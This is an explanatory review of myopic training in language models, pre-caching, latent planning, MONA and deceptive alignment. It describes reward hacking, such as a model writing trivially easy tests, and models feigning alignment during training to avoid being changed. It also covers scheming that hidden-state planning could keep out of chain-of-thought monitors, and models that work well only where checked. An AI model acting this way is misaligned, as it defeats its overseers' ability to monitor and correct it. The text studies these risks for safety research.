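Developers who use reinforcement learning can also limit how far back credit reaches. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to do this. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

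Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the tests credit for that later reward, so it favors tests that are trivially easy to pass.

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with two quantities that belong to the current step:

$$G_t=r^I_t+r^A_t$$

The first, $r^I_t$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A_t$, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. In the example, the model gets no credit for the tests when the program passes. Instead, the overseer approves the tests if they look useful and gives them a low score if it sees that they check almost nothing. The model can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer recognizes their value.

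Farquhar and colleagues conclude that training can reduce multi-step reward hacking if the foresight comes from an overseer's approval rather than from optimization. The model may hack within single steps instead, which they consider easier to address. For example, it might write tests that look thorough but aren't. But training would give it no incentive to learn an opaque strategy that unfolds over several steps, because that would earn it neither more reward nor more approval. However, training also can't discover a good long-term strategy if its early steps look useless to the overseer.

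This differs from the myopic training that Wu and colleagues used. They blocked the gradient inside attention, while MONA changes the factor that multiplies it:

| Training method | Can later errors or rewards shape earlier hidden states? | Can later reward favor an earlier choice of words? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | yes | no |
| Next-token prediction with the signal blocked in attention | no | no |
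| Ordinary reinforcement learning | yes | yes |
| MONA | yes | only within a step |

When a step is a whole response instead of a single token, words early in the response still get credit for how the response turns out. MONA's change to the rewards also doesn't stop a model from pre-caching, because gradients from later steps can still flow back through attention to the hidden states those steps read.

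### Does reinforcement learning add latent planning?

The policy gradient can reward a model for planning its words. That doesn't show that models trained this way plan more, but Hanna and Ameisen suggest that they may. Under teacher forcing, a model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant" still continues from the correct article. In reinforcement learning on its own output, it has to continue from its mistake, and the mistake can lower the reward for the whole response.

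This is still a hypothesis. No published study appears to have compared latent planning in the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues used a model trained with reinforcement learning in their work on look-ahead, but compared it with a different, larger model.

The closest comparison is in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, which examined the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of the programming tasks that the tuned model solved, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

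That suggests tuning helps with planning in particular, and chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. But the researchers chose only tasks that the tuned model got right, so the base model couldn't have outperformed it, and the tasks that required planning may have been harder.

In one of the failures, the base model already had the right plan. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The model represented both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. This fits their suggestion that tuning helps a model choose between competing plans, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the tuning.

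A commenter on Murphy and Megan's post had expected something like this. The commenter argued that language models already compute predictions about later tokens, and that reinforcement learning mainly finds those predictions and uses them in whatever way raises the reward fastest. On this view, reinforcement learning would change how much a model relies on the predictions more than what they contain.

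*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) offers some indirect support. The researchers trained transformers on a cube puzzle and used probes to measure how accurately the models represented the cube's state. They then applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. With the same amount of fine-tuning, models with more accurate representations improved more, so the benefit of reinforcement learning depended partly on what earlier training had encoded in the hidden states. But the probes didn't measure plans for later tokens, and the result doesn't rule out that longer reinforcement learning creates new kinds of planning.

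A direct test could run the rhyme or "an" interventions on saved copies of a model from before, during and after reinforcement learning. It would also need a second model trained for the same amount to imitate good responses from another source. Otherwise, any improvement might come from extra training on verse or grammar instead of from crediting words for later reward.

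## What the evidence means for safety

Some AI safety researchers became interested in myopia because they worried about deception. A model could behave well during training to keep its developers from changing it, then behave differently afterward. That strategy gives up something now to gain more later, so a myopic model, which never makes such trades, should have no reason to adopt it. Pre-caching looks like a problem for this argument, because a model that pre-caches can give up some accuracy on the current token for accuracy on later ones. Whether it is a problem depends on what kind of gain the model is trading for.

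### Why a short-sighted model would have no reason to deceive

Evan Hubinger and co-authors describe the worry in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended. If the network understands how training works, it may temporarily pursue the developers' objective to protect its own. They call this deceptive alignment.

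In one toy example, developers train a robot to go to corner A of a small grid, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B. The robot makes five runs, and training can change it only after each of the first two.

| What the robot does during training | What training does | Episodes in which it reaches B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to B | makes it go to A from then on | 1 |
| Goes to A both times | leaves it unchanged | 3 |

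If the robot's objective covers all five episodes, its best strategy is to go to A until training ends. If the objective covers only the current episode, the robot goes to B immediately and training corrects it. Myopia therefore makes a bad objective visible while the developers can still fix it, although it doesn't make the objective itself better.

Hubinger and his co-authors give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend beyond the next training update, the model must understand what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of being changed to end eventually. A myopic model doesn't meet the first condition. They say it is unclear when training would produce a long-term objective, but think it most plausible when the task requires planning across episodes.

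### Is myopia over single steps easier to check?

A later proposal by Hubinger, *AI safety via market making* (2020), depends on a stricter kind of myopia. One model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question. A second model writes arguments meant to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. If the second model maximizes its total reward over many rounds, it can present relevant information a little at a time and collect a reward for each piece. If it maximizes only its reward for the current round, it should present everything relevant at once.

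Hubinger calls this per-step myopia. Per-episode myopia is weaker and allows a model to plan within a whole debate or task but not beyond it. He suspects that per-step myopia is considerably easier to verify. One would only have to find out whether the model plans over several steps at all, rather than whether its planning stops at the end of the episode.

The experiments on latent planning make this look harder. A step in Hubinger's proposal can be a whole written argument, and language models sometimes plan within a piece of text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it selected "rabbit" before writing the line. If researchers found planning in such a model, they would still have to show that the planning stopped at the end of the current argument, which is much like the problem with episodes.

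They could avoid this by treating each token as a step. But an ordinary language model would then fail the test for harmless reasons, since it sometimes chooses words to fit a rhyme several words later.

### Short-sighted agents that still hold back

Even a model with a purely short-term objective might act as if it valued the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. A myopic agent should press the button. An agent that doesn't press it resembles a deceptive agent, because both give up a reward now for more later.

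But suppose the agent reasons that it makes the same choice in every episode. If it presses the button now, it presumably also pressed it last time, so this episode started with a loss of 10 points. Always pressing gives −9 points per episode, compared with 0 for never pressing. The agent therefore won't press the button, even if it values nothing beyond the current episode.

Uncertainty can have the same effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth time step. An agent that doesn't know the current time step won't press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step, because the expected loss is then greater than 1 point. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave deceptively in case it is.

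Myopia also limits only how far ahead an objective extends, so a myopic agent could still have the short-term objective of doing well in training, whatever the training rewards. According to the post, this is unlikely because such an objective is more complicated than most training goals and gradual improvement probably wouldn't lead to it.

These arguments are about idealized agents and are not based on observations of language models. One commenter on the post expected current reinforcement learning to teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate with copies of themselves, if training includes situations where they could. The commenter was still concerned about agents that are uncertain about their own situation.

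Hubinger didn't think these problems were fatal. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* (2021), he strongly doubted that finding a proper definition of myopia was a fundamental obstacle. He pointed to a decision rule called LCDT, under which an agent assumes its actions don't affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. He acknowledged that the rule is somewhat unnatural, because someone has to define what counts as an agent.

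### Doubts about the concept

Other researchers doubt that the concept of myopia is clear enough to test in language models, or relevant enough to be worth testing. Several raised objections in the discussion of the 2022 experiment with toxic answers.

One commenter saw short-sightedness in word prediction as more of a metaphor than a technical concept, and gave the example of beam search. Beam search generates text by keeping several possible continuations and preferring those with the highest total probability. It takes later words into account when choosing earlier ones, which removes most of the short-sightedness within a sentence. Yet switching to beam search seems very unlikely to make a model much more or less safe.

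Another commenter criticized a common definition, on which a model is non-myopic if it accepts a higher loss on the next token to get a lower total loss over several. The probability of two tokens is a product:

$$P(w_{n+1},w_{n+2}\mid \text{text})=P(w_{n+1}\mid \text{text})\;P(w_{n+2}\mid \text{text},w_{n+1})$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones. The best prediction for $w_{n+1}$ is therefore the same whether training scores that token alone or a later one too, and a perfect predictor doesn't have to give up accuracy on one to predict the other. Real models aren't perfect predictors, though, and a model with limited capacity can still use some of it for later tokens. Wu and colleagues measured models of this kind.

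A third commenter argued that researchers mostly care about deceptive alignment, and that myopia matters only as far as it resembles the thinking that could lead to deception. This commenter wouldn't have expected the kind of myopia in the experiment to be among the five most important things to track.

These objections are strongest against myopia about tokens. It is easier to test whether a system acts to influence its own future. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* describes a "unit test" in which a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step, so a consequence-blind system shouldn't cooperate. But the game has the same structure as the button example. A system might cooperate because it values later reward, or because it treats its choice as evidence of what its earlier self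 did, and we might not be able to tell which from its behavior alone.

### From preparation to goals

Training scores each of a language model's predictions only on the next token, but the training signal from later tokens also reaches earlier hidden states. In the task with the sines, that signal taught a model to store numbers that were useless for its current prediction. These results on pre-caching undermine one argument for the safety of language models, which is that a model trained this way computes only what serves the next token and so can't be preparing for anything later.

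Such hidden states also don't show that a model has long-term goals. The model with the sines stores them because this made its later answers more accurate in training, and it has no preference about what those answers should be. Deceptive alignment requires a model to favor some outcomes and choose its outputs accordingly. A model that pre-caches may trade accuracy on one token for accuracy on another, but under teacher forcing this doesn't affect which tokens come next.

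So a weaker version of the safety argument still holds. Pretraining on text that people have already written doesn't reward a model for choosing words for their effects. Wu and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this, however large the myopia gap is in bigger models.

This conclusion is about what training rewards, and a model might still be unsafe. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that a consequence-blind model will still predict what power-seeking people would do. The power would go to the simulated character rather than to the model. That distinction matters for deceptive alignment, but it does little to protect a user who receives the character's advice or gives the character access to a computer.

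*Non-myopia stories* lists several ways a model might also become less short-sighted than its training objective. For instance, the model might adopt the long-term goals of the people it simulates, or training might favor long-term goals because they are simpler. The experiments on pre-caching don't show how likely either is.

Latent planning is more relevant to safety than pre-caching, because a planned word influences the words that lead to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, chose words to set up "rabbit" later in its output. Still, a model can learn to do this from next-token prediction, because human poets plan ahead and the model is trained to predict what they write. The result shows that models can have some of the abilities deception would require, but not that they have a motive to deceive.

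A model could be dangerous even if its objective ended with the current task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models whose only goal is to score well on their current task. Such models might be less likely to collude across tasks, and developers would probably notice their early misbehavior. But they might do good work only where someone can easily check it, which would make them unreliable for difficult safety research.

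### Plans that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can check this text for signs of bad intentions. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argued that this chain-of-thought monitoring is a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026). If hidden states can hold plans, those plans might not appear in the written reasoning.

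How much of its reasoning a model can leave out of the text depends partly on how many steps the reasoning needs. If a chain of calculations is too long for the network's layers, the model has to write out intermediate steps, as it did when counting in Xu and colleagues' Parity task. A monitor is most likely to see the important steps in tasks like this.

Written reasoning is less informative on easier tasks. Probes could often predict the answer to a commonsense question before the model had written any argument, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could settle on an animal without revealing it. A plan that takes only a few steps to work out could therefore never appear in the text.

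Hanna and Ameisen give safety as a reason to study latent planning. They note that researchers have read models' chains of thought and caught them scheming, or secretly working toward their own goals. A model that could plan well without writing anything might escape such checks. But they judge latent planning "still nascent" in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, where they found little complex planning.

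That is reassuring about those models, because preparing for "accountant" by writing "an" is far from pursuing a secret goal through a long series of actions. It is much less reassuring about the leading models, which are probably far larger, because planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 family. When writing couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku had already planned further ahead than any of the Qwen models did.

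In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This doesn't by itself show that the model plans more in its hidden states.

Changes in architecture could also make written reasoning less necessary. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, so it can do a longer chain of calculations without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts fear that AI companies will adopt and extend this technique until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

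Researchers could monitor a model's hidden states as well as its text, but the tools are not ready. Hanna and Ameisen say that few researchers have mapped circuits in open models with more than 8 billion parameters. A secret goal also might not lead to one revealing word like "rabbit". Researchers would then have to trace the causes of a more general action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, which the method allows in principle but hardly anyone has tried.

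### What myopic training would guarantee

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopically trained models might be safer or easier to interpret. If everything a model computes at a position is directly aimed at predicting the next token, researchers have fewer possible purposes to consider. Wu and colleagues leave this hypothesis to future work.

The guarantee is narrower than it sounds, because blocking the signal changes what training rewards and not what the model is able to compute:

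| What a model might do | Does myopic training stop it? |
|---|---|
| Learn to store something because the loss at later positions rewards it | yes |
| Store something because the same weights need it at other positions | no |
| Represent a future word in order to predict the next one | no |
| Reuse at later positions what it computed earlier | no |
| Imitate a writer who is deceiving someone | no |

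The second row describes what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. Because of it, a feature found in a myopic model may not help predict the next token at that position. The third row matters for unwritten plans. A myopic model could represent "accountant" to choose "an", and a more capable one could work out a character's secret intentions to predict what the character says next. It would have to do this without help from states that training had shaped for later use, which might limit how elaborate the plan could be.

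The clearest safety benefit of myopia concerns filler tokens. If a model can do useful work while it writes a row of dots, a monitor can't learn anything about that work from the text. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models may be unable to use filler tokens this way, and their multiplication model did get worse when they added extra zeros. Circuit sharing might still allow some useful computation on filler tokens if the model had learned the same calculation at positions where it helped predict the next token.

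Myopic models could also be harder to understand. A calculation can be easier to follow when a model divides it into steps at different positions. In the sine task, for example, researchers could read the ordinary model's stored values with a linear probe. No one appears to have compared how well researchers can explain myopic and ordinary models.

### The cost, and what later training could undo

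Myopic training raised GPT-2 small's perplexity by 13%, and the results with Pythia suggest that it hurts larger models more. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports informal experiments with similar results. Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. The loss in performance was minimal in the smallest models and increased with size.

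The post gives no figures and warns readers not to treat its experiments as strong evidence. But the experiments usefully supplement the Pythia results, where the myopic models started from ordinary pretrained ones and the training settings changed with size. If the trend continues, myopia would reduce performance most in the largest models, where deception would also be most dangerous.

Even if a developer accepted that drawback, reinforcement learning could undo much of the benefit. After myopic pretraining, the developer might remove the block in attention and reward the model for whole responses. Errors and rewards at later tokens could then shape earlier hidden states, and the model could learn to pre-cache.

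Keeping the block would prevent that, but it wouldn't keep the model consequence-blind. The policy gradient scales each token's update by the rewards that follow it, and this update can reach the hidden state that produced the token without passing back through attention from later positions. If choosing a token led to a high reward a thousand tokens later, training will make that choice more likely, even with every connection between positions blocked. Myopic training as Wu and colleagues define it therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to choose words for their consequences. To prevent that, a developer would also have to limit how far back rewards reach, as MONA does.

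Rewarding models for longer tasks revives the original worry about deception. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. He expects this from long episodes and from short ones designed to encourage long-term planning. Such goals would meet the condition for deceptive alignment that myopia was supposed to rule out.

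Researchers do not yet know how quickly reinforcement learning would change a myopic model. They could find out by pretraining a model myopically, training it further with reinforcement learning, and testing at intervals whether it has begun to use filler tokens or to plan its rhymes at the line break. No one appears to have published such an experiment.
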